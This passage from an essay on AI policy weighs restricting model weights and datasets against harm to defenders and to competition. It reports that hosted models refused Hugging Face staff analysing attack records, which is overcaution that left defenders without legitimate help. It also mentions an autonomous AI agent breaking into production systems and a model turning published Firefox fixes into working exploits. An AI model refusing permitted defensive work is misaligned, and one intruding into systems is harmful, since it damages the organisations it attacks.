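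Defenders sometimes need a model at short notice. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. The company's staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial hosted models they tried refused because the records contained real attack code. They completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own servers, which also kept the records private. This case concerns access to model weights, but artifact controls would hinder defenders in a similar way if they delayed models like GLM-5.2.

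Commey suggests that providers create an emergency mode for identified responders, or that organisations keep a vetted model on their own servers. Either would probably have worked for Hugging Face, a well-known company with skilled staff. But a small hospital might not have applied for emergency access in advance, and it may not have time to prove its identity during an emergency.

One incident isn't enough to establish whether attackers or defenders gain more from open models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive Clem Delangue argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, thinks this is overstated. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. This concerns how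 quickly each side can use a model once it has one.

### Competition

Open-weight models put pressure on prices. In AISI's tests, a long hacking run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, which may not reflect what the models cost to run, and V4-Pro was the weakest of these models on that test. Open-weight models still give customers an alternative for many jobs. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's growth.

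Secrecy about artifacts would make it harder for new companies to build such alternatives, which benefits a leading developer whether or not the secrecy makes anyone safer. Commey observes that a laboratory may want more restriction than is good for society, because it keeps the profits and doesn't suffer the harm to defenders who go without the artifacts. A company may also restrict too little, releasing a model to undercut a competitor while other people suffer the harm from misuse.

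Owners could license datasets and software to smaller companies on fair terms. That might work for a chip maker such as NVIDIA, which wants more people to train models. But a developer that sells its own model has an incentive to overcharge potential rivals or refuse them a license, so a regulator would have to set and enforce the terms.

Another reply is that weaker competition would be a benefit, because developers without close rivals can spend more time on safety. This would require the controls to hold back the strongest rivals, but controls on general software and data mostly hold back the weakest. The leading developers could end up competing as hard as before, with fewer small companies to keep prices down.

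### When publication helps attackers more

Security researchers often favour publishing software flaws because publication pushes the vendor to fix them. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue that AI researchers can't assume publishing their own work will help defenders in the same way. The effect depends partly on whether attackers could get the same knowledge some other way, and whether defenders can understand it and put a fix in place. Publication is most likely to favour attackers when they wouldn't otherwise have had the knowledge and defenders can't act on it in time.

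Even software defenses can be deployed too slowly. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Attackers and defenders had the same information, but users had not yet installed the fixes.

Under these conditions, a collection of ordinary bug-fixing tasks like SWE-smith looks safe to publish. It was cheap to build from public programs, so any serious attacker could make a similar set. Defenders can train models on the tasks to repair code, then send out the repairs as updates. Some of that skill would also help attackers find flaws, but withholding the collection would hardly prevent that. If a collection includes real flaws that users have not yet patched, its owner should wait to publish it until most users have installed the update.

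Publishing new measurements of which genetic changes make a virus spread more easily would help attackers more than defenders. It would give most attackers data they could not produce without specialist laboratories. Defenders could use the data too, but developing a vaccine and getting it to billions of people takes far longer than copying a file.
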